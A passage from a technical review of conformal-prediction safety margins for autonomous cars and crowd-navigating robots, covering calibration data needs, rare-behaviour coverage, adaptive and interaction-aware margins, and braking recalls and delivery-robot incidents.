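The drop from 49 collisions to 10 is too large to be due to chance. In a comparison, margins based on a bell curve covered 100% of positions instead of 99%, but the average time to goal rose to about 10 s.

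The 99% guarantee has weaker support than the collision figures. For a miss rate of $\delta$, the quantile rule needs at least $1/\delta-1$ calibration runs, or it returns an infinite margin. Strawn and colleagues specify a 1% miss rate divided over 80 steps, which requires 7,999 runs, but they collected only 1,000. Their finite margins must come from a looser division or from counting several forecasts per run. They also acknowledge that the network only approximately learns to respect the margins. All the other agents in the test followed the same learned policy, so none behaved in an unfamiliar way.

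The more recent *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) aims for much higher coverage. It calibrates the estimated pose of a person near a robot to 99.99% coverage, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. Its regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from a standard constant-speed model. It recorded four critical failures in 265 billion random placements, but these placements don't add human movements that were missing from the recordings.

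### Average coverage and rare behaviour

A 95% guarantee doesn't specify which 5% of cases the margin may miss. Suppose 2% of scenes contain unusual behaviour, or about four of the 199. Nine errors are larger than the 190th, so all four unusual scenes can be among them. Overall coverage is still 95% if the margin covers about 97% of the ordinary scenes:

$$0.98\times0.97+0.02\times0\approx0.95.$$

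In the kerb example, a pedestrian who walks into the road at 2 m/s is 3.3 m from the forecast position when the car arrives. The 0.9 m margin doesn't reach the car's path, which is 2 m away, so the filter lets the car continue. The guarantee still holds, because this scene is one of the misses it permits.

Average coverage, like ADE, can therefore hide poor performance in dangerous cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that a conformal step brought coverage close to its 95% target, but an assessor would want the same figure for hard braking and sudden lane changes alone. *SPARC* (2026) states that conformal guarantees for motion forecasts hold on average, and that strong guarantees for particular situations remain an open problem without further assumptions.

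Raising the target can reduce misses in unusual scenes. If these scenes make up a share $s$ of all scenes, the miss rate among them can be as high as $\delta/s$. For a 2% share, that is 100% at a 95% target, 50% at 99% and 5% at 99.9%. But a margin that covers most people who step out has to be about 3.3 m wide, and the filter applies it to every pedestrian standing at the kerb, so the car brakes for all of them, much as it would with a worst-case set.

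### Margins for groups and margins weighted by risk

An engineer can calculate a separate margin for each kind of scene, using a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The engineer sorts the examples into groups that don't overlap and applies the quantile rule within each, so the coverage guarantee holds for every group (*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, 2026). *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to overlapping groups, such as children and people seen at night, and to groups whose membership is uncertain.

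Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrated 8 s forecasts separately for four situations in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving:

| Situation | Coverage at 90% target | Average region | Coverage at 95% target | Average region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
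| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

At the 90% target, the region at intersections was seven times as large as in normal driving, so a single margin would fit neither. Results for lane changes fell slightly short of both targets. The largest region is about the size of five tennis courts, so a filter that used it would leave the vehicle little room to drive. The group labels also need checking, because the "roundabout" group consists of scenes in pick-up and drop-off areas.

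Each separate margin has to be set from its own data. If 2% of scenes are unusual, an engineer has to record about 10,000 scenes to obtain 199 unusual ones. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 scenes, obtaining 199 examples takes about two million scenes.

The filter must also be able to identify a person's group before the person moves, so it can use "standing at the kerb" but not "about to step into the road". Margins can be computed for groups defined by what people went on to do, but the forecast region must then include every outcome that is still possible, each with its own margin, so the filter would again brake for everyone at the kerb.

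Conformal risk control takes a different approach and gives each miss a cost. The engineer picks the smallest margin $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $L_i$ is the cost in scene $i$, $B$ is the highest possible cost and $\alpha$ is the permitted average. If every miss costs 1, then 199 scenes and $\alpha=0.05$ allow nine misses, the same as the quantile rule.

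Now suppose a miss counts as 10 if the person enters the car's path. With 199 scenes, $B$ alone uses up the whole allowance, so the margin has to cover every calibration scene. With 1,999 scenes, the misses may add up to 90. If about 40 people in those scenes enter the car's path, the margin can miss at most nine of them, whereas the ordinary rule could miss all 40. The tenfold weight usefully protects against these dangerous misses, but it requires about ten times as much data.

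*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calibrates the final safety judgement instead of the forecast. A vision-language model labels the planned path safe or unsafe based on a picture of it. The calibration adapts to the scene and limits the probability of missing an unsafe path, which is the error that matters most, but it requires enough examples of unsafe paths.

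### Margins that adapt while driving

Adaptive methods drop the exchangeability assumption and correct the margin during the drive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the miss rate used in the quantile rule after each measurement:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Such a miss lowers $\delta_t$, so the next margin is set to a larger past error. If $\delta_t$ falls to zero, the margin becomes unlimited, so Dixit and colleagues cap it at what is physically possible.

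They prove that over $T$ steps the average miss rate exceeds the target $\delta$ by at most $(\delta_0+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, where $\delta_0$ is the starting value. If $\delta$, $\delta_0$ and $\gamma$ are all 0.05, the bound allows two extra misses, however long the drive. At ten steps a second, a drive of about 17 minutes has 10,000 steps and may include up to 502 misses. The proof does not limit when they occur, and a few at the wrong moment can cause a collision. It also covers only forecasts one step ahead and assumes that the planner can always find a plan that respects the margins.

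The learning rate largely determines what happens just after a sudden change. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb starts walking at 2 m/s, while the forecaster keeps predicting that they will stay at their current position. The software measures their position perfectly ten times a second and takes its margin from the last 31 errors, which were tiny while they stood still. As they walk, the error in forecasts made before they moved grows by 0.2 m per step.

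With $\gamma=0.05$, two misses push $\delta_t$ below zero, so the filter switches to the physical limit after 0.2 s and the car stops in time. With $\gamma=0.005$, it would take 11 misses to push $\delta_t$ below zero, and until then the margin can't exceed the largest error so far. The margin doesn't reach the car's path until 0.5 s, when the margin is 1 m and the pedestrian is 1 m from the path. The car then crosses the pedestrian's line at 4.4 m/s.

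A learning rate can also be too high. With $\gamma=0.05$, a second miss within 1.9 s of the first triggers the physical limit, and noisy measurements could easily cause two misses that close together. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. The adaptive planner found a workable plan in 81% to 84% of runs, while a method that assumes errors follow a bell curve did so in 97% to 98%. They attribute the difference to sudden jumps in the margin when the learning rate is too high.

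When the adaptive planner had a workable plan, it avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time, and its passing distance was 55% to 64% of the other method's. But these success rates exclude the runs in which it had no workable plan, which are the runs where a vehicle would need a fallback manoeuvre.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adapt the threshold at which a learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter takes over. They call the resulting guarantee "soft". In a simulated car course with fixed and movable obstacles, unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one. The car reached roughly as many goals as with the fixed threshold, though far fewer than with no filter. However, the filter's own learned safety value determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the comparison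 isn't independent evidence of fewer collisions.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object that an average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment. They instead enlarge the margin in advance to cover any distribution shift up to a chosen size. In ten simulated settings, the enlarged margins kept coverage at or above the 90% target, while coverage with fixed margins fell as conditions moved away from the calibration data.

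The size of the shift is hard to choose, and Rahaman and colleagues say it is impossible to know without some prior knowledge of the new setting. The shifts they tested were mild, with speeds 5% to 10% higher and slightly different destinations. Each planning step took up to 0.5 s, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 6 m.

A shift can also make margins needlessly large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) separated nuScenes scenes by speed and aimed for 90% coverage. It reached 89.7% on scenes like the calibration data and 99.8% on the others. High coverage in a new setting may therefore mean the filter is too cautious there.

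### Calibrating one system and deploying another

Adding a margin can itself cause distribution shift, as pushing the robot arms off their path did. Tabbara and colleagues had this problem with learned Hamilton-Jacobi filters in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, with one vehicle ahead and another oncoming. They collected calibration drives in which a backup controller took over when the estimated safety value fell to zero. From these drives they calculated how much the estimate tended to overstate safety, and subtracted that margin from the estimate in use. The backup controller then took over earlier than it had in training, in situations it had not learned to handle.

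Tabbara and colleagues trained five such filters and tested each in 50 runs. Without a filter, 46% of runs ended in a collision or off the road. With a filter, 2% to 22% did, and the worst filter had the largest margin (2.37, compared with 0.87 for the best). Failures did not fall steadily as the confidence level became stricter, though they should have. The researchers suggest that the likely reasons are the small number of runs and the changed threshold.

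The changed threshold is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The filter with the largest margin also overstated safety the most, so it may simply have been the worst of the five. Rerunning it with the original threshold would help separate the two explanations.

Forecast errors recorded before a margin was added may no longer apply once the margin makes the car brake earlier. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) repeatedly collects new data with the updated controller and recalibrates the margins until they settle. Recalibrating also matters when people react to the robot.

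As a final check, Tabbara and colleagues test the complete system exactly as it will be deployed. Their combination of all five filters failed in two of 50 runs. They can therefore be 95% confident that it is safe in at least 88% of runs, provided the starting situations in use resemble those in the test.

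## When the forecast depends on the robot's own movement

People react to a robot's movements, so a change in the robot's plan can change what its software should forecast. In a crowd, if the software forecasts people as though they ignore the robot, every path can look blocked, and the robot stops. If it forecasts that they will make way, the robot can move, but moving is unsafe when somebody doesn't make way.

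### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call the first half of the dilemma the "freezing robot" problem. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that sharper forecasts would not solve the problem, although growing uncertainty seems the obvious cause because a simple forecaster lets each person's possible positions spread until together they cover the floor. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot with 0.6 m between them, and the robot needs 0.9 m to pass. Even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot leaves no path between them. People get through such gaps because everyone moves a little, and here the two walkers would each need to move 15 cm aside.

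Trautman first tested this on video of pedestrians at a university building in Zurich, giving each planner the start and destination of a real pedestrian. Over ten runs, paths averaged 403 pixels for a planner that forecast each person independently, 378 for the pedestrians themselves and 370 for a planner that forecast cooperation. The comparison favors the cooperative planner because the recorded crowd had already made room for the real pedestrian and might not have done so for a robot.

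In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues then sent a real robot 6 m through lunchtime crowds in a university cafeteria, for a total of 488 runs. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

| Forecast used by the planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at equal crowd density |
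|---|---|---|---|
| Each person independently | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, with one known goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The cooperative planners had a larger share of their runs in sparse crowds than the first planner did. The last column corrects for this by applying their published rates at each density to the first planner's mix of densities. The correction reduces the best planner's advantage from a factor of 3.3 to about 2. In the densest crowds, the best planner had only five runs, and all five were unsafe.

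A fourth planner moved only straight ahead, at up to 0.3 m/s, and only when its forecast for the next half second was clear. It was always safe by design, but it could not make progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

People also have to notice a robot before they can make way for it. The first version, a camera and laptop about 3 feet off the ground, was nearly invisible to diners once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator also walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd. The 19% figure therefore applies to a conspicuous, slow and escorted robot. *Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without relying on people to cooperate.

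### Models of how people react

The cafeteria planners used a joint forecast, which assigns a probability to a whole set of paths, one for the robot and one for each person:

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)=\frac1Z\,\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\,p(f_R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f_i).$$

Each $p(f_i)$ is the forecast for one person alone, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\psi$ is small if any two paths come close at the same moment. The software finds the most probable set of paths, and the robot follows its own path from that set.

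A small example shows where the expected cooperation comes from. A robot's own path is straight ahead with probability 0.8 and a detour with 0.2. An approaching person, considered alone, keeps straight with probability 0.7 and steps aside with 0.3. Let $\psi$ be 0.01 if both go straight and 1 otherwise:

| | Person keeps straight | Person steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes straight | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
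| Robot takes a detour | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |

In the most probable combination, the robot goes straight and the person steps aside. If the robot goes straight, the model raises the person's chance of stepping aside from 30% to 98%. That increase comes entirely from the choice of $\psi$, not from any observation of this person. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a correct forecast and add that "presumably, this is untrue". Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, argue that hand-made factors based on distance capture only simple interactions, so they learn the joint forecast instead.

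Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, use a best-response model for traffic. The car chooses its action $u_R$ by working out how a driver would answer it:

$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x,u_R,u_H).$$

$R_R$ and $R_H$ are the rewards of the car and the driver. This car merges ahead of the driver and predicts that the driver will brake, whereas a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. It also learned to back up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. In a user study, drivers changed their behavior as the car had planned. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the interaction as a leader-follower game in which the car leads.

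The weak point is that the planner treats the driver's single best response as certain, even though Sadigh and colleagues assume noisily rational drivers when they fit $R_H$. A driver looking at a phone does not respond at all. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the older approach, which treats drivers as moving obstacles, as physically safe but defensive and hard for others to read.

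Game-theoretic filters still guard against the worst case, but they try to infer what kind of person the robot faces. Hu's belief-space filter distinguishes people on foot from Segway riders, and could also infer whether a driver is willing to yield. Wrong inference would remain the main danger. It occurred in 101 of the 107 unsafe encounters even among those that Hu's classifier had rated trustworthy.

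### Merging ahead of a driver who may not yield

An automated car is travelling at 6 m/s behind slow traffic in a lane that is about to end. In the next lane, another car is 14 m behind and travelling at 12 m/s. If the automated car moves over and the other driver starts braking at 3 m/s² after 1 s, the other car closes the gap by

$$6\times1+\frac{6^2}{2\times3}=12\ \text{m},$$

which leaves 2 m. If the driver does not brake, the cars collide at a closing speed of 6 m/s.

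The automated car could instead wait and merge behind. A third option is to edge towards the line without crossing it, and to complete the merge only if the other car slows. The costs below are invented, with a collision set at 100:

| Action | Driver yields | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead at once | 0 | 100 |
| Edge over and watch | 1 | 4 |
| Wait and merge behind | 2 | 2 |

If the driver yields with probability $p$, the expected costs are $100(1-p)$, $4-3p$ and 2:

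| Probability of yielding | Merge ahead | Edge over | Wait | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | Wait |
| 80% | 20 | 1.6 | 2 | Edge over |
| 95% | 5 | 1.15 | 2 | Edge over |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.02 | 2 | Merge ahead |

Waiting is best when $p$ is below 67%, edging over when it is between 67% and 99%, and merging ahead only when it is above 99%. A worst-case filter always waits because it doesn't use $p$. A filter that allows a 5% risk of collision permits merging once $p$ reaches 95%, where merging has more than four times the expected cost of edging over. A filter that drops any hypothesis with a probability below 20%, as Hu's does for a person's class, would permit merging once $p$ exceeds 80%.

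These thresholds leave little room for error in $p$, and "yields" covers a range of responses. If the driver brakes just as hard but half a second later, the cars still collide, at about 2.4 m/s. Google's Lexus had the same problem in 2016, when it relied on a bus slowing down. Edging over is attractive because the car can observe part of what it would otherwise have to forecast, but this works only while the car can still stay in its lane.

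### Why old data stop applying

An engineer might estimate $p$ from recorded traffic by counting how often the car behind slowed when somebody merged ahead of it. This estimate is misleading because human drivers choose when to merge. Suppose 600 of 1,000 approaching drivers would yield. People who watch for signs of slowing might merge ahead of 500 of those 600 but only five of the other 400. In the recordings, the driver behind then yields in 500 of the 505 merges (99%), which is just enough to make merging ahead look best. If an automated car then merges ahead of everyone, the driver behind yields only 60% of the time, and the expected cost is 40.

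The robot's own data can go out of date in the same way. In the kerb example, 199 recorded scenes gave a margin of 0.9 m with 95% coverage. Suppose 2% of pedestrians stepped out while the recording car kept its speed. If the engineer then makes the filter slow the car near kerbs, and 30% of pedestrians step out in response, the old margin will be too small for most of that 30%. This does no harm while the car keeps slowing, but it becomes dangerous if the filter releases the brakes because the pedestrian is forecast to stay put.

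In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical example in which a barrier filter's margin fails for this reason. The system must keep $x\ge0$. The model is $\dot x=u$, but the true dynamics are $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, so commands have the opposite effect from the one predicted. The old controller always sends a negative command, which moves the system away from the boundary, so its safety record is perfect. A filter with a margin $r$ taken from that record requires $u\ge r$ at the boundary. That command pushes the system out of the safe set, and the model error there is at least $2r$. The example is extreme, but it shows that a perfect record under one controller may not carry over to the next.

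### Simulating the reaction before moving

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates the margin for each new plan. The robot first plans as if its forecasts were exact. A simulator then generates people's reactions to that plan. The software measures the forecast errors and sets new margins, and the robot plans again. The cycle repeats up to a fixed number of times.

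They tested this in 100 simulated crossings among ten people, with a coverage target of at least 75% over five time steps:

| Method | Reached goal without collision | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin, calibrated without a robot | 99% | 85% | 11.35 s |
| Adaptive margin, set by the worst-forecast person | 98% | 91% | 11.66 s |
| Interaction-aware margin, three rounds | 98% | 93% | 11.12 s |

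Simulating reactions raised coverage without slowing the robot, but there is no evidence that it prevented collisions. Coverage with the fixed margin also stayed above its target, so the test did involve a shift, but a mild one.

The formal guarantee holds only if the plan and the simulated reactions settle. Even then, it bounds the probability of avoiding everyone by $1-\alpha NT$. With a miss rate $\alpha$ of 0.05 per step, ten people and five steps, this is

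$$1-0.05\times10\times5=-1.5,$$

so it guarantees nothing for the crowd as a whole. The larger limitation is the simulator. The people in the test followed the same avoidance rule, ORCA, as those in the calibration, and ORCA assumes that everyone helps to avoid collisions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect real people to require more rounds. More rounds would not help with a person whose reactions the simulator never produces.

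### Limiting how much each update can change

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, collect data under the current policy and add an allowance for the next one. If $q_j$ is the margin calibrated under policy $\pi_j$, the next margin must satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|.$$

The constant $\beta$ limits how far people's paths can shift for a given change in the robot's actions. The allowance for this shift comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, a technique that keeps the margin valid for any shift up to a stated size.

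The new policy itself depends on the new margin. The researchers therefore combine both effects in one number, $\kappa$, which limits how much the required margin can change for each metre of change in the margin used. When the measured margin is smaller than the current one, the update is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the robot starts with a cautious margin of 2 m, the data show that 1 m would have been enough, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The next margin is 1.2 m, and the extra 0.2 m covers the reaction to the less cautious policy.

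A simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian used a forecaster deliberately designed to omit the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The method kept coverage at its 90% target while the margin shrank and settled at about 0.78. A margin calibrated once without interaction stayed near 0.54, and its coverage fell almost to zero. When the margin was recalibrated without the allowance, coverage also fell close to zero in the early rounds, then recovered. These differences in coverage may overstate the danger, because a pedestrian who moves away from the car makes the forecast wrong but the encounter safer.

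In a second test, with one quadcopter flying among five others, the margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m. All the methods avoided every collision, which the researchers attribute to the other quadcopters being trained to avoid collisions. The margin settled even though the researchers set $\kappa$ to 0.6, and their proof that it settles covers only values below one third.

The method needs an initial margin that is already safe, which is reasonable because an engineer can start with a worst-case set. It also assumes that small changes in the robot's actions cause only small changes in people's paths. This is doubtful for pedestrians, who often choose between crossing and waiting. If a pedestrian crosses at 1.5 m/s when a car slows slightly but waits when it doesn't, the two possible positions are 3 m apart after 2 s. An arbitrarily small change in braking can change that decision, so no finite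 $\beta$ describes the pedestrian's response.

Each update also needs fresh data. For a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, the formula in the 2025 paper requires almost 15,000 encounters per update. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Cherenson and Panagou use an exact binomial rule that needs at least 299. They extend the allowance to teams of different robots and prove that coverage holds after each update. They can derive limits on each robot's reactions from its dynamics and control software, but nobody can do that for a pedestrian.

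*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead gives more weight to encounters in the old data that the new policy would produce more often. This method needs no limit on reactions, but it can't supply encounters that the old policy never produced. Engineers also usually have to estimate the weights, which can reduce coverage, according to the 2026 paper on barrier filters. None of these results comes from a trial among real pedestrians.

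### Robots that struck or obstructed people

Little public information is available on delivery robots, and no source shows that a forecast was at fault in any of the incidents below. Most reports describe only what a witness saw or what the company said.

The incident closest to this section's dilemma is a September 2025 collision in West Hollywood between a Serve Robotics delivery robot and a man on a mobility scooter. The man said the robot had repeatedly cut him off, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), while the company said the robot had tried to give way and then stopped completely. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), he says he just wanted to travel through a public space "safely and unimpeded". Both accounts could be true if the robot and the rider kept moving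 to the same side to let each other pass. That would suggest the robot forecast the rider's reaction poorly, but late detection or indecisive planning could look the same from outside.

A Starship robot at Arizona State University ran into an employee after "abruptly changing direction", and she fell and was injured. According to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian company offered promo codes to apologize*, the robot began to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. It could have reversed because its forecaster had lost track of her, because she was in a blind spot, or because its reversing logic was faulty.

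In Chicago, a man trying to catch a bus tripped over a Serve robot and said he needed stitches. The company said he had walked away without visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him (Chicago Tribune, 2026). Only one case has a stated technical cause, which was a sensing failure. In March 2026, a Serve robot shattered a glass bus shelter in the city, and the company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1567*, 2026).

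A robot can also cause harm by standing still, which a test that counts only collisions would miss. Humanoid Liability's *Sidewalk delivery robot injuries* describes a 2019 case in Pittsburgh in which a robot blocked a wheelchair user from getting onto the pavement after crossing a busy junction, leaving the person in the road. The source is an unsigned web page, so this is weak evidence.

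## Choosing the response and counting the cost of caution

A car that stops in the wrong place can cause harm, as the delivery robot in Pittsburgh did, so a filter that finds a conflict still has to choose how to respond. Most filters brake, but a filter can also steer, hold its course or, if it acts early enough, slow down gently.

### Brake, steer, hold course or slow early

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to steer around something grows only in proportion to speed. Suppose the car in the kerb example can swerve at 5 m/s² and has to move 2 m sideways. With the same 0.3 s delay, this takes 1.2 s:

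| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 7.7 m | 9.6 m |
| 12 m/s | 15.6 m | 14.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 39.3 m | 23.9 m |

Although steering seems like a good option at 20 m/s, the car needs another 2 m of width to straighten up, and the filter must also forecast how everyone in the space the car is entering will move. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas began with a swerve that relied on one such forecast.

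Holding course is sometimes the best response to a threat from behind. A motorcycle travelling at 15 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s closes the gap at 5 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, it slows to 4 m/s and the gap closes at 11 m/s. A filter that brakes for every forecast collision, whatever its direction, would make this one worse.

Slowing early is the gentlest option. If the pedestrian at the kerb may walk at up to 2 m/s, a car can pass at 8.4 m/s without further intervention. To slow to that speed from 12 m/s at a mild 2 m/s², it has to start about 27 m away. Slowing down and speeding up again adds about 0.8 s per pedestrian. *Vision Zero* (2019) also argues for preventive braking that builds up gradually. Emergency braking is abrupt and can surprise the driver behind, so engineers tune it to produce very few false alarms and accept more misses. A false alarm does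 less harm when the braking is gentler, so the system can respond to weaker evidence.

Early caution can still make a vehicle more passive. In simulation, *SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer to a learned planner. Collisions fell by 95% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but passive behaviour rose by 29.5%.

### A left turn with no safe way to stop

Braking can protect a car against one movement by another road user but expose it to a different one, as in the Cruise crash of 2022. Suppose an automated car, 4 m long, is turning left into a side street at 5 m/s. It has to cross an oncoming through lane and then an oncoming right-turn lane, each 4 m wide. As its front enters the through lane, an oncoming car in the right-turn lane is 18 m away, travelling at 10 m/s.

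The other driver may slow to 7 m/s and turn right, reaching the automated car's path after 2.1 s. Or they may pull into the through lane and go straight on, arriving after 1.8 s. If the automated car brakes, it stops after 3.6 m, across the through lane but just short of the turn lane. If it continues, it clears the through lane after 1.6 s and the turn lane after 2.4 s. Assuming the other driver does nothing to avoid a collision, the outcomes are:

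| Action | Other car turns right | Other car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Passes 0.4 m in front | Hits the side at 10 m/s |
| Continue | Hits the rear at 7 m/s | Passes 0.2 s behind |

A filter that relies on a single forecast brakes if the forecast is "turns right" and continues if it is "goes straight". A filter that limits the worst outcome over both movements continues, because the worst outcome is 7 m/s if it continues and 10 m/s if it brakes.

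The worst-case choice isn't necessarily the best one. If harm grows with the square of impact speed and the other car turns right with probability $q$, braking has an expected harm of $100(1-q)$ and continuing has $49q$. Braking is better once $q$ exceeds 67%. At 90%, continuing, which is the worst-case choice, has more than four times the expected harm of braking. When neither action is safe, an engineer has to decide between limiting the worst possible harm and limiting the average harm, which again depends on the forecast.

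A third option is to accelerate. At 3 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, the car clears both lanes in under 1.8 s and avoids both collisions, provided nobody is crossing the side street. A filter whose only fallback manoeuvre is braking can't choose this action. It would have been even better to start crossing only when the oncoming car was at least 21 m away, because continuing at 5 m/s would then have been safe against both movements.

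### Recalls for unneeded hard braking

Unneeded interventions have injured people. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within five days, first in Las Vegas and then in San Francisco. Both vehicles had a safety driver. Zoox acknowledges in its chronology that the first vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, the motorcyclist was riding between lanes and crossed behind the vehicle from left to right, and the software wrongly predicted a collision.

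Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025. According to Shepardson and Sophia (2025), the filing describes two triggers: a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the light has just turned green, and a motorcyclist or cyclist approaching quickly from behind. Zoox had updated its whole fleet by November 2024 and told NHTSA that neither issue had recurred since April. It preliminarily considered neither a defect, given their low severity and likelihood. But NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the vehicles, twice as many as Zoox's chronology describes.

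Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles in August 2024. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible causes of unexpected braking when another road user suddenly approached from behind. The software could mispredict the follower's path, the sensors could lose precision at such close range, or the car could react wrongly to an apparent risk ahead. Only the first is clearly a forecasting error. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related, but it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

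The table compares these with an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, using figures from NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) on Cruise and NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) on Tesla:

| | Zoox | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 258 | 1,194 | 695,000 |
| Braking events | Not published | 7,632, whether needed or not | About 25,900 reports of unexpected braking |
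| Collisions to which the vehicles contributed | 4 | 10 | None identified |
| Injuries | 3 | 4 | None |
| Outcome | Recall | Recall | Closed without action |

Cruise's figures work out to one collision per 763 hard-braking events. This ratio doesn't measure the risk of an unneeded stop, because NHTSA counted every event above a threshold, including those that may have prevented a crash. All four Zoox collisions and all four of Cruise's injury crashes involved a vulnerable road user.

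At highway speed, Teslas typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds before their drivers pressed the accelerator to override the system. NHTSA found that the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so its filter has to release the brakes itself once the evidence for a conflict disappears.

Reducing hard braking can also remove protection. In April 2025, an e-bike rider in San Francisco set off before the light changed, then veered into the path of an unoccupied Zoox vehicle that had just started moving on a green light. Zoox says the vehicle was right to brake hard but could not avoid contact. The situation closely resembled the first trigger in the recall, except that the danger was real. Four days later, another Zoox vehicle braked too late in Las Vegas.

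### What companies claim about independent layers

A second layer could catch a wrong forecast without making the main software more cautious. Zoox's safety case (2026) describes a collision check that evaluates each planned path "using its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), adds that this system processes raw sensor data in parallel with the main software, using both geometric algorithms and deep learning. The two systems are substantially separate, although they apparently use the same sensors.

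Zoox has published much less about how well the check works. It tests rare collision-avoidance scenarios in simulation and requires its robotaxi to do at least as well as a typical human driver, but it gives no results and no rate of missed conflicts or unneeded stops. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox does not define the "significantly safer" in its target or state what its fleet achieves. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

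Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that one component, the World Decoder, forecasts other road users, generates the car's own paths and produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, one error could affect both the path and the check. Neither post specifies which forecast the layer uses or how often it intervenes.

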